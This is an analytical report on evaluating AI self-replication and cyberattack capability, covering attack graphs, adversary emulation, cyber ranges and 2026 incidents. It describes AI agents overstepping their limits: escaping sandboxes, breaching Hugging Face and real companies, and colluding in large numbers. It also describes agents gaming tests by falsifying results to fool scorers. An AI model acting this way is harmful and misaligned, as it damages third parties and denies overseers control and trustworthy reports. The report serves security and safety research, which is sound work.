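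Almost none of the tests include defenders. The worm's network had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion monitoring. The worm also made no attempt to hide and left consistent traces. Defenses would make it harder for the worm to spread, though a worm built to hide would be harder to catch. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which would give staff at a real company some time to respond, but how much they could do in that time is unknown.

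The nearest thing to an opponent in these tests is the automated process that removed copies in Zhang and colleagues' second scenario. It followed a fixed rule, whereas a human defender might look for what the agent had done in response. Even so, many agents that could replicate failed the full task. OpenAI's o4-mini and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on both created copies in all ten trials, so both would have scored perfectly on a test that only measured whether they could start a copy. But o4-mini never secured the service, and Qwen3-32B did so only once. The copies usually went into the same group that the process was shrinking.

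### Why component scores cannot simply be multiplied

Few tests cover the whole sequence, and multiplying real scores for each stage from different studies can badly overestimate or underestimate the chance of completing it. The previous section multiplied invented scores to show that the chance of completing a path could be much lower than a 60% average suggests.

In the first experiment by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 runs and produced a working copy in 9 of them, or 30%. In the second experiment, a copy of the model attacked a different target and gained full control in 107 of 114 runs, or 94%. If full control had led to a working copy as often as in the first experiment, about 28% of all runs would have produced one (0.94 × 0.30 ≈ 0.28). The actual rate was 10 in 114, or 9%.

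The rate of producing a working copy after gaining control fell from 30% to 9%, with 95% confidence intervals of about 17–48% and 5–16%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The model and the weights to be copied were the same, but the agent was now working from a machine that another agent had set up, and it had a different target. The data show that a stage's success rate depends on more than the model, but not which of these changes mattered.

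One reason is that errors build up. An agent can pass a stage while leaving behind a problem that only matters later, such as an untidy installation or a nearly full memory. Guan and colleagues note that small models may find a password and then lose track of it before they need it. A component test of logging in would normally start by giving the model the password, so it could not detect this.

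Success at one stage can also make another easier. Some of the worm's targets required a password, and the worm usually had to find it on another machine first. Its chance of entering those targets therefore depended on which machines it had already captured. An attack graph represents this dependence with an arrow from the machine where the password is found to the machine that requires it, but an average success rate for "using passwords" does not show it.

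If nothing is known about how the stages depend on each other, their separate scores only set limits on the overall chance. For n stages with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the chance of completing all of them is

- at most the lowest of the rates;
- at least p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

If each of four stages has a 0.6 chance of success, the chance of completing all four could be anything from 0 to 0.6. Multiplying gives 0.13, which is correct if the stages are independent. If the same runs tend to succeed at every stage, the true figure could be several times higher. Even the range of 0 to 0.6 assumes that each stage is as difficult in a full run as in its own test, which the Palisade results make doubtful.

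The number of attempts an agent gets matters just as much. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families on pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds with probability p per attempt has a pass@10 of 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so it needs a p of only about 0.07 to reach 50%. The probability of completing four such stages is 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06 if the agent gets ten attempts at each, but about 0.00002 if it gets one. Which figure applies depends largely on whether a failed attempt alerts defenders, and the tests don't include any.

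Retrying helped the worm a lot. About 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and it then copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled. A single attempt produced a copy about 0.44 × 0.88 ≈ 39% of the time, yet the worm reached 62% of the network because different copies kept returning to the difficult machines until one copy got in.

The success rate depends on how it is averaged. It was 44% when the researchers counted every attempt equally. When they counted every machine equally, it was 52% for published software flaws and 55% for more general weaknesses such as poor configuration. The rate per attempt is lower because difficult machines add many failed attempts, while easy ones are compromised quickly and then add no more. Anyone who puts a paper's success rate into an attack graph needs to know whether it was calculated per attempt or per machine.

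Finally, a model may not need the stage being tested. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the public weights instead of copying them, so being bad at copying weights would not have stopped them. The worm sometimes changed its own code after a failed attempt. Its designers had not planned for this, and because they could no longer trust its logs, they had to check every machine independently. Multiplying the scores along one path gives the chance of completing that path, but a model that finds another path can have a higher chance of success.

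### When one easy case stands for a whole technique

Evaluators can also overstate their coverage. A technique in a catalogue is a general kind of action, and a test uses particular cases of it. If those cases are easy, marking the technique "tested" gives little evidence about other cases.

In a small home experiment, Saxton installed a language model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that runs part of his house and asked it to write commands for the lights, though the commands were not connected to anything. The model wrote a correct command to set the kitchen light to 40 percent. When asked to dim the hall light to about a third, it worked out the right number but broke a formatting rule. When asked to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it wrote the command instead of refusing. Based on the first request alone, a catalogue could have marked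 "controls household devices" as demonstrated.

Replication tests have the same problem, with higher stakes. The worm's rate of taking control ranged from 34% to 72% across five broad categories of attack. In a separate test of three recently published weaknesses, it succeeded in 15 of 17 attempts (88%) on one machine and 13 of 27 (48%) on another, so the overall rate of 61% is a poor guide to either machine.

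The five "in sequence" entries for starting a copy refer to different tasks, so they are weaker evidence than five tests of the same task would be, even though this stage looks like the best covered in the table. For the agents tested by Zhang and colleagues, the cluster's management software did most of the work of starting a copy. The Fudan agents had to find and install missing software themselves. Guan and colleagues found that the worm kept making errors when it tried to set itself up, so they gave it purpose-built tools. The 88% success rate depends on those tools, though the model still had to deal with the cases in which they failed.

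Success rates also don't measure what a model does after it replicates. In the first scenario of Zhang and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every trial. Claude created 20 copies over ten trials and never exceeded what the task required, while Qwen created 66 and exceeded it every time. This comparison supports the researchers' conclusion that replication success is a poor proxy for risk. But the agents were doing legitimate work in which extra copies were useful, so creating too many is better evidence of carelessness than of an attempt to escape.

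An entry would be more informative if it recorded the specific case, what the researchers supplied and how many attempts the model had. Catalogues tend to use a single label, perhaps partly because these details are harder to show in a coloured grid.

### How quickly the labels age

A correct label can also soon become outdated. The Loss of Control matrix, published in April 2026, put success near 0% for repeated replication, in which a copy obtains resources and makes further copies, and labelled the technique "theoretical". It listed no evidence for adapting to unfamiliar or consumer hardware.

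The entry on repeated replication was out of date after about a month. On 7 May, Air and colleagues reported copies that broke into new machines and installed further copies there. In most runs, however, the researchers' own software started each new round. When the agent had to start the round itself, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in only 2 of 32 runs (6%). The four-machine chain did continue by itself, but the researchers had prepared every target. A fair label would now be "partial" rather than "full", because no copy had to find or pay for its own computers.

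The hardware entry was out of date by October, when Zhou and Freeman reported that a small model could get a model running on most of the device types they tried. This setting was simplified too, and getting a model to run is only part of what a population of copies would need. In March 2025, before the matrix appeared, the Fudan researchers had reported successful replication onto machines with missing software, restricted network access and too little disk space. If the entry is read broadly enough to count those machines as unfamiliar hardware, it was already out of date when it appeared.

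The worm study appeared in June 2026 but used a model from 2025, so a reader who treats it as a measurement of current models will probably underestimate them. A useful label for a result would give the date of the model as well as the date of the test.

Capability labels mostly become too low over time, since models improve and old ones remain available. But a label that rests on one weakness can become too high once defenders fix that weakness. Evidence about untested stages can also become outdated because developers change their defences, so a reassuring result from last year may describe defences that are no longer in place.

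### Gaps that researchers leave on purpose

Some gaps exist because filling them would be dangerous, so an empty cell in the table is not necessarily one that researchers should fill. For example, testing whether a worm can avoid determined defenders requires building a worm that is good at avoiding them, which Guan and colleagues chose not to do.

In other cases, researchers run the test but withhold the details. AISI says it does this for its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. A detailed task can amount to a tested plan with the difficult parts marked. Publication can also spoil the test, because later models may train on the task and then score well without being more capable in general.

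Outsiders have to take much of the result on trust because they cannot tell how hard AISI's tasks are, how much help the model received, or whether a failure came from the model or the harness. This missing detail is also why AISI's column in the table has to follow its broad areas. The Fudan researchers objected to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's unpublished harnesses for the same reason, and published the details of their own. The objection matters most when a developer cites its own low score as a reason to release a model.

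Two teams that published about a month apart in 2026 differed in how much they released. Air and colleagues published their code, prompts and run records. Guan and colleagues withheld the worm's code, most of its tools and how it organises its reasoning. Before publishing, they consulted their university and informed several Canadian government bodies. They plan to release the test network, and the university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access to the worm.

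The difference has some justification. Palisade's harnesses for the open-weight models were general-purpose and already public, whereas the Toronto team built a special one and credited it with much of the worm's success. Publishing that harness would have given attackers the part they would find hardest to produce. But if the harness matters that much, outside checking is also more important, because the team's claim about it is difficult to assess without seeing it.

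Vetted access could be a reasonable compromise, depending on who does the vetting and how many people they approve. Guan and colleagues want the field to agree on rules for what to withhold, drawing on biosecurity and the way security researchers disclose software flaws. They also recommend that someone other than the scientific reviewers check how a team contains its experiments.

To judge coverage, outsiders need to know what access the model started with, what the researchers supplied, how many attempts it had and how many runs reached each stage. Much of this is not especially sensitive, because it doesn't explain how to carry out a step. Palisade's stage counts, for example, show how far GPT-5 got despite its final score of zero, and readers can understand them without details of the weakness. AISI could probably publish similar counts for its high-risk tasks without describing the tasks.

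## Can adversary emulation test the whole sequence?

Companies that defend ordinary networks also need to test whole intrusions, not just the separate steps. One method is adversary emulation, in which a team reproduces the known behaviour of a particular attacker. The team has to get from each step to the next as the attacker did, so the exercise covers a sequence. But it requires a good record of how the attacker behaves, which is hard to get when the attacker is an AI model.

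### How emulation differs from other exercises

Suppose the payroll office wants to test how well it protects its salary records. It could hire penetration testers, who would try to find as many usable weaknesses as possible in an agreed set of systems and report what to fix. It could also hire a red team, give it a goal such as changing one person's salary, and let it choose the route. The red team may not need a software flaw if it can persuade someone at the helpdesk to reset a password. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) reports that red teaming exposes gaps in processes, policies and staff behaviour as well as in technology, but that manual exercises are slow and costly.

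Evaluators also red-team AI companies. METR has used a human red-teamer embedded at Anthropic, and AISI has a team that tests the monitors AI companies use internally.

Automated attack simulation is cheaper. Software carries out a fixed list of attacker actions, perhaps every night, and records which ones the defences detected. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) says such tools follow their set procedures whatever the defenders do. A real attacker would probably try another route if one were blocked.

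To emulate an adversary, the office would choose a criminal group that has robbed other payroll departments and have a team copy what that group did. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes the purpose as checking whether defences detect or stop a specific adversary's techniques across the whole attack. In practice these exercises overlap. MITRE's Caldera software, for example, automates emulation by planning the steps that follow a break-in and matching them to ATT&CK techniques.

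### Running an exercise

The team first chooses an attacker that is relevant to the organisation and well documented. It then uses reports of past intrusions to write a plan that lists the techniques in order and states what each should achieve. MITRE publishes detailed plans of this kind. Where the reports have gaps, the team has to guess and should mark those parts of the plan as guesses.

Before the exercise starts, the team and the organisation agree on which systems are in scope, which actions the team must avoid and who can stop the exercise. This agreement matters even more when an AI agent carries out the attack. In August 2026, AISI disclosed an incident during a comparison of two simulated networks that involved seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access to mirror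 a real attacker's tools, and that in a few runs they used it to act against real systems.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. It resumed most of the work around the start of October. Human testers usually understand that outsiders are off limits without a written rule, but for agents the organisers have to build that limit into the network.

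After the run, the team compares its record with what the defenders saw. Suppose the plan had ten actions, and the office's logs recorded eight, its software raised an alarm for five, and staff responded to one. The office would look much better protected if the team counted logged actions than if it counted staff responses. MITRE runs public evaluations of security products in a similar way. In one round, with products from 11 companies, it emphasized blocking attacks and giving staff useful context in alerts more than before, partly because too many alerts exhaust staff.

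The office then makes repairs, and the team repeats the same plan. This is an advantage of a fixed plan over open-ended red teaming. If a red team took a different route the second time, the office could not tell whether its repairs had worked or the new route was harder. However, the defenders may become good at stopping that plan but few others.

### An attacker with hardly any history

The main difficulty is that emulation copies observed behaviour, and there is hardly any record of rogue AI models like the one ATT&CK keeps for human groups. The existing evidence also dates quickly, because a new model can replace an old one within months and behave differently. In September 2026, AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. An emulation plan based on the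 earlier models would have given this behaviour too little weight.

The incidents of 2026 have arguably begun to supply the missing record. AISI, for instance, has published an account of its own incident and a later analysis of why the model involved, Mythos 5, behaved as it did. But several of the incidents happened during evaluations, and these are probably better evidence of how agents overstep a task than of how a model would try to leave its developer's control.

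A stronger reply is that an exercise can test defences without predicting the attacker exactly. Any intruder who copies a very large file out of a network has to move a lot of data, so an exercise with a harmless file of the same size can show whether anybody notices, whom they tell and how long they take to respond. Exercises based on a thin record are still better at exposing weak defences than at showing that defences are strong. Defenders who miss a simple, conspicuous version of an attack would almost certainly miss a better one, but those who catch it have shown only that they can catch that version.

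A bank has to imitate a criminal group because the group will not take part, but an AI developer can use its own model in the exercise. Experiments by Balassone and colleagues suggest why this could matter. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ATT&CK profile of one of five state-linked groups from Russia, China or North Korea and had it attack simulated networks. In the ten experiments where it took over the network, 55–80% of the techniques it used appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating.

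That percentage is the precision of the imitation. If O is the set of techniques observed and D is the set documented for the group, then

- precision = |O ∩ D| / |O|, the share of the agent's techniques that belong to the group;
- recall = |O ∩ D| / |D|, the share of the group's techniques that the agent used.

An agent that used 12 techniques, 9 of them from a profile of 40, would have a precision of 75% but a recall of only about 23%. An agent can therefore have high precision while imitating only a small part of the profile. Many groups also share common techniques, so an agent given no profile might still score fairly well.

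In eight of the ten experiments, the agents also took over the same piece of the defenders' software and used it to direct the attack, although no group's profile included this. This is a flaw if the aim is to imitate a particular group. It is still useful evidence for a developer, because the model fell back on the same behaviour whichever group it was imitating, and a plan copied from human attackers would have missed that behaviour.

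If the exercise uses the real model, the organisers don't have to guess how skilled it is. They still have to tell it to attack, so the exercise doesn't test its propensity to attack. The model may also work out that it is in an exercise. In April 2026, AISI described a sandboxed agent that identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

### Tests built around the stages of an attack

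In early 2025, Google DeepMind and MITRE each published a framework that ties tests of AI models to what human attackers do at each stage of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues, at DeepMind, started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They selected seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware, and analysed them using the seven phases of the Cyber Kill Chain. They then used breach records and experts' estimates to look for bottlenecks, the phases that require the most time, effort or skill from attackers.

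Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated their tests on the bottlenecks because making a hard phase easy changes more than speeding up an easy one. The tests were 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, in each of which the model could run up to 30 commands to find a hidden piece of text. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50: both of the simplest, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

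Its success rates by skill were 40% for operational security (which includes avoiding detection), 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. If each challenge belongs to one group, the only counts that fit these percentages and the total are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, so the last two rates rest on one success each. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations had neglected evasion and persistence, where AI showed significant potential. They may be right, but six successes by one model are weak evidence for ranking the phases.

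The framework was meant to show defenders where AI would make attacks easier for people, and it does this sensibly. Some challenges combined several skills in a simulated network, but the results are still scores for individual components of an attack.

*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents MITRE's framework and three trial benchmarks. One is a multiple-choice test about attackers' techniques, on which DeepSeek-R1 became the first model to answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* reports that 30 questions covered 44 ATT&CK techniques. This coverage is very limited, since a model can describe a technique correctly and still fail to perform it. In another benchmark, models acted as attackers in a simulated network called CyberLayer, and newer models from Meta and Mistral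 did markedly better than earlier ones.

OCCULT's design is more interesting than these early scores. Two of its developers told Infosecurity Magazine (*MITRE: Russian APT28's LameHug, a Pilot for Future AI Cyber-Attacks*) that they wanted to measure how well a model performs an action, how it adapts over time and how visible it is to defenders. They connected the simulation to Caldera and to BloodHound, a tool that maps attack paths through the accounts on a company's network. The result comes close to a single system that combines an attack graph, an emulation tool and an AI attacker.

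MITRE's more recent emulation work focuses instead on threats to AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for emulating these threats, beginning with outsiders who feed hidden instructions to an organisation's chatbot, and plans to add the playbooks to Caldera. Because the AI system is the target, as in most of ATLAS, developers worried about a rogue agent would have to write their own scenarios.

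Separate challenges have become much less informative about the strongest models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Irregular, which supplied DeepMind's 50 challenges under an earlier name, has since built a benchmark around whole scenarios. Its *CyScenarioBench* argues that isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of a real attack and the way its steps depend on each other.

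### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which people or AI agents can practise attacks without touching real systems. AISI's 2025 trends report describes a range with nine flags that together make up one attack, each of which takes a sequence of actions to reach. AISI published results for the first three flags. Models were increasingly able to reach the easiest of the three but seldom reached the other two. Because AISI tested each flag in isolation, these were component tests, even though they took place in a range.

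AISI scores its 2026 ranges by how far a model gets in one continuous run, so the results can't be read as later scores on those three flags. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, added a newer version of Mythos Preview and results from a second range, "Cooling Tower". A harder range, "Zero Energy", followed in December.

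| Range | Model | Completed runs | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December |
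| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December |

Small differences in skill have large effects over 32 steps. If every step had the same chance p of success and a run ended at the first failure, the chance of finishing would be p³². A model that cut its failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would then finish about 60% of runs instead of 30%. Under the same assumptions, a 30% completion rate would imply an average of about 18 steps per run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April, which suggests that the hardest steps come late. The rise from 3 to 6 completed runs could be partly chance, because ten runs are few (the 95% confidence intervals are about 11–60% and 31–83%).

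The ranges are also cheap to run. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that completed Anthropic's replication test. At these prices, a company could repeat an exercise after every repair, which few can afford to do with human red teams. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier.

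Zero Energy is the most important of the three ranges for a study of attack paths. In The Last Ones, AISI had arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route. The models found attack paths that the range's designers had not intended, and an emulation plan written beforehand could easily have omitted them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is strong evidence of reliability because it implies a true success rate of at least about 76% at the usual 95% confidence level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that only an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

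Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists the main caveats: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. Real networks have set-up errors too, so the lack of defenders is probably the more serious limitation. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

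None of this amounts to a test of self-exfiltration. The Last Ones begins when the attacker already has access to the network. This is a bigger head start for an outside attacker than for an agent that works on the developer's systems, although such an agent would start in a sandbox, and AISI tests sandbox escapes in a separate benchmark. The range also ends when the attacker controls the network, before the model has to find or copy any weights. A completed run may also overstate the model's ability, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

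### Adding defenders

Several teams have added defenders to their ranges, usually other AI agents. Balassone and colleagues ran 20 sessions covering five imitated groups, two ranges and two defending models. Each session lasted about six hours, including 30 minutes for the defending agent to strengthen the network before the attack began. The attackers won all ten sessions on the company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. Every session on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

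The network affected the results far more than the group imitated or the defending model did, but it is less clear how much the defenders achieved. In the team's earlier work, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 4 hours to take over a company range and about 48 to take over a military one. Six hours may therefore have been too short for the attackers on the military network to succeed. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of workable routes and were repeating the same scans well before the end. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which built the attacking system and one of the two defending models.

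*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Balassone et al., 2026) measured the effect of defenders more fairly, by running the same attack on the same network with and without them. It reports that the defending agents reduced attackers' success by between 0 and 55%, a range so wide that an average would be of little use to a particular company.

Tests that include defenders can also measure how conspicuous an attacker is. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges published in June, found that AI systems set off decoys, left warning signs when defences were active, and often failed at attacks with many steps. It concluded that they could not yet reliably carry out an attack from beginning to end. Zero Energy has since made that conclusion out of date for unmonitored networks, but it provides no evidence on whether the newer models are any less conspicuous.

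AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Even these will not show how a particular developer's staff would react to an overnight alarm about one of the company's own agents. To find out, the developer would have to run the exercise with its own staff and procedures, and it would have good reasons to keep the details private.

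## Do the security incidents of 2026 fit the attack-path model?

The real intrusions of 2026 are a harder test of the attack-path model than any exercise, because nobody had planned the routes or prepared the targets. The best documented is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives the time of many of the agents' steps to the minute, and outside researchers studied the agents' behaviour separately.

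### From a sealed test to another company's servers

In July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct internet access and supposedly without contact with other agents. The agents could still install software packages through an internal service that downloaded them from the internet. OpenAI had switched off several of the safeguards that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

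The trouble with the internal service had begun two months earlier, in training runs.

| Date (2026) | Change in the agents' access |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the internal service |
| 26 June | Agents become administrators of the internal service |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the service offline, removes the agents' access and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
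| 9 July | Agents take over the machine beneath a sandbox, and an outside customer's application at the cloud company Modal |
| 10 July | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face logins that users had left exposed |
| 11 July | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face's production servers, then run commands on them |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to groups of Hugging Face machines |
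| 13 July | Agents copy private source code before Hugging Face shuts them out, and again become administrators of OpenAI's internal service |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, and agents take over an OpenAI research cluster |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They went from the first server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

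OpenAI had several warnings before 8 July. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network, but on-call staff traced the scanning to an evaluation and advised that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the internal service crashed it, and the engineers who investigated found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They closed the route the agents had used and revoked a login that many sandboxes shared. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, although the leaders handling the incident did not understand that agents were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's own training may have accidentally reinforced some of this behaviour.

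OpenAI was also slow to discover the intrusion. Hugging Face detected it first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI. The following day, investigators found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

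### What the agents were trying to do

Every published account agrees that the agents were trying to pass their evaluation tasks. OpenAI's first disclosure (2026) said they were looking for the test's solutions. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) differs somewhat from OpenAI's account, concluding that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

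Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that set. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI's version did not. They could have submitted the answers and passed, so they did not need to break into Hugging Face even to cheat.

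About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of them ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI quotes one agent that described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but prioritised the goal, and others that refused to take part.

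METR's findings are good evidence of the agents' motives, with some limits. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and they could not rule out that one of the two models involved had misled them about its own incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

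*Scientific American* reports that Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense of a model with malicious goals of its own. The incident is strong evidence that agents will break through security to finish a task, but very weak evidence that they would do so to get away from their developer.

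### Did any weights leave?

None of the reports lists model weights among what the agents copied. OpenAI lists credentials, limited internal data, four private code repositories and private benchmark files. It does not explicitly say that no weights were copied, and METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the break-in. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, according to The Record, but that finding does not address whether models were copied.

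The file sizes also suggest that the agents never attempted the hardest part of self-exfiltration. The largest download for which OpenAI gives a size was 731 megabytes. The Qwen model in Palisade's replication tests is about 160 times larger, and the leading closed models are much larger still. The research cluster that agents took over on 19 July ran the sandboxes, and OpenAI does not say that it stored weights. On this evidence, the incident was a sandbox escape followed by an intrusion, with no sign of self-exfiltration or replication.

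The Hugging Face incident does provide evidence about the stage where agents face active defenders, which no published replication test covers. Hugging Face detected the agents and shut them out about two days after they first extracted secrets from its servers. That was quick by ordinary standards, but too late to stop the agents from copying private source code on 13 July.

### Other routes to the internet

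OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had to find hidden text on a simulated network built by the evaluation company Irregular. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed left the test connected to the internet.

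The three models involved behaved differently:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target and attacked a real company of the same name. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and did not stop when it recognised that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.
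- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic does not report how many runs had an open connection, so we can't tell how often an agent with one would attack a real system. The company states that Claude neither exfiltrated itself nor deliberately tried to escape, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That assessment is fair to the research model but lenient toward Opus 4.7, which had enough evidence to stop. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also concludes that both companies' models stayed focused on their assigned evaluations.

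The escape test of Claude Mythos Preview differed again because the model was told to escape. According to the safety report Anthropic published with the model in April, a simulated user told an earlier version to get out of its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model broke through restrictions that should have limited it to a few services and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of what it had done on several public websites without being asked. The weights were on a separate, better protected system, and the model showed no ability to reach them.

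A requested escape is evidence only of capability. But Anthropic also found that the model bypassed network restrictions during training, without being asked, to download data that made its task easier. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, using the same technique as in the requested escape. An early version refused when testers pressed it to steal weights, but Anthropic ran that check within a 24-hour window and acknowledges that it missed the most worrying behaviour seen later.

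These cases would start at different points on an attack graph. OpenAI's agents and Mythos Preview had to gain internet access, while the Claude models in Irregular's test already had it. Mythos 5 also had access in the UK AI Security Institute's incident, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers had granted it deliberately. Counting all of these cases as escapes would exaggerate how often models have broken out.

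### What the attack-path model gets right

The OpenAI incident closely follows the pattern of privilege escalation. The agents used their control of the internal service to reach the internet, where they found exposed logins that let them submit material that Hugging Face's servers processed. Woodward, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, thought the agents stood out for combining several weaknesses but hadn't invented a wholly new kind of hacking.

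Preconditions also explain why some agents got further than others. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained a temporary login, but it covered only one machine, and the system refused the agent's requests for more access. An agent running the internal model started from a similar position, found a login with wider rights, and went on to the cluster. In a logical attack graph, these would be two arrows from the same node, only one of which leads to further access.

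Shared credentials fit the model best, because Dacier and Deswarte designed their privilege graph for rights that people grant deliberately without seeing their combined effect. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same login to the internal service so that agents could install packages. The shared login also let agents exchange messages, and in June it was their starting point for becoming administrators. Credentials also outlasted the agents that stole them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to become administrators again.

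The incident also contains a cut-set problem like the one in the payroll office. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the machine beneath its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it. It then went through the internal service, a route the controls had left open.

The warnings of May, June and early July all involved that same service. An attack graph would have placed them on one path, but they went to separate teams as separate reports. Such a graph must be built from trustworthy records. METR found deliberately falsified results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, but similar tampering could hide steps from a human investigator.

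In the laboratory, agents that Irregular placed in a simulated company also bypassed access controls while doing ordinary office tasks.

### What a graph of known weaknesses would have missed

On 6 July, a graph of OpenAI's known weaknesses would have shown no way out of the sandboxes. The engineers had closed the route that agents used in June, and nobody knew of another. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents got back on the internet through a flaw in the same service that the service's developer had not known about. They later found more unknown flaws in that service and at Hugging Face. The graph would therefore have been most misleading just after the repair, when OpenAI had to decide whether to resume testing.

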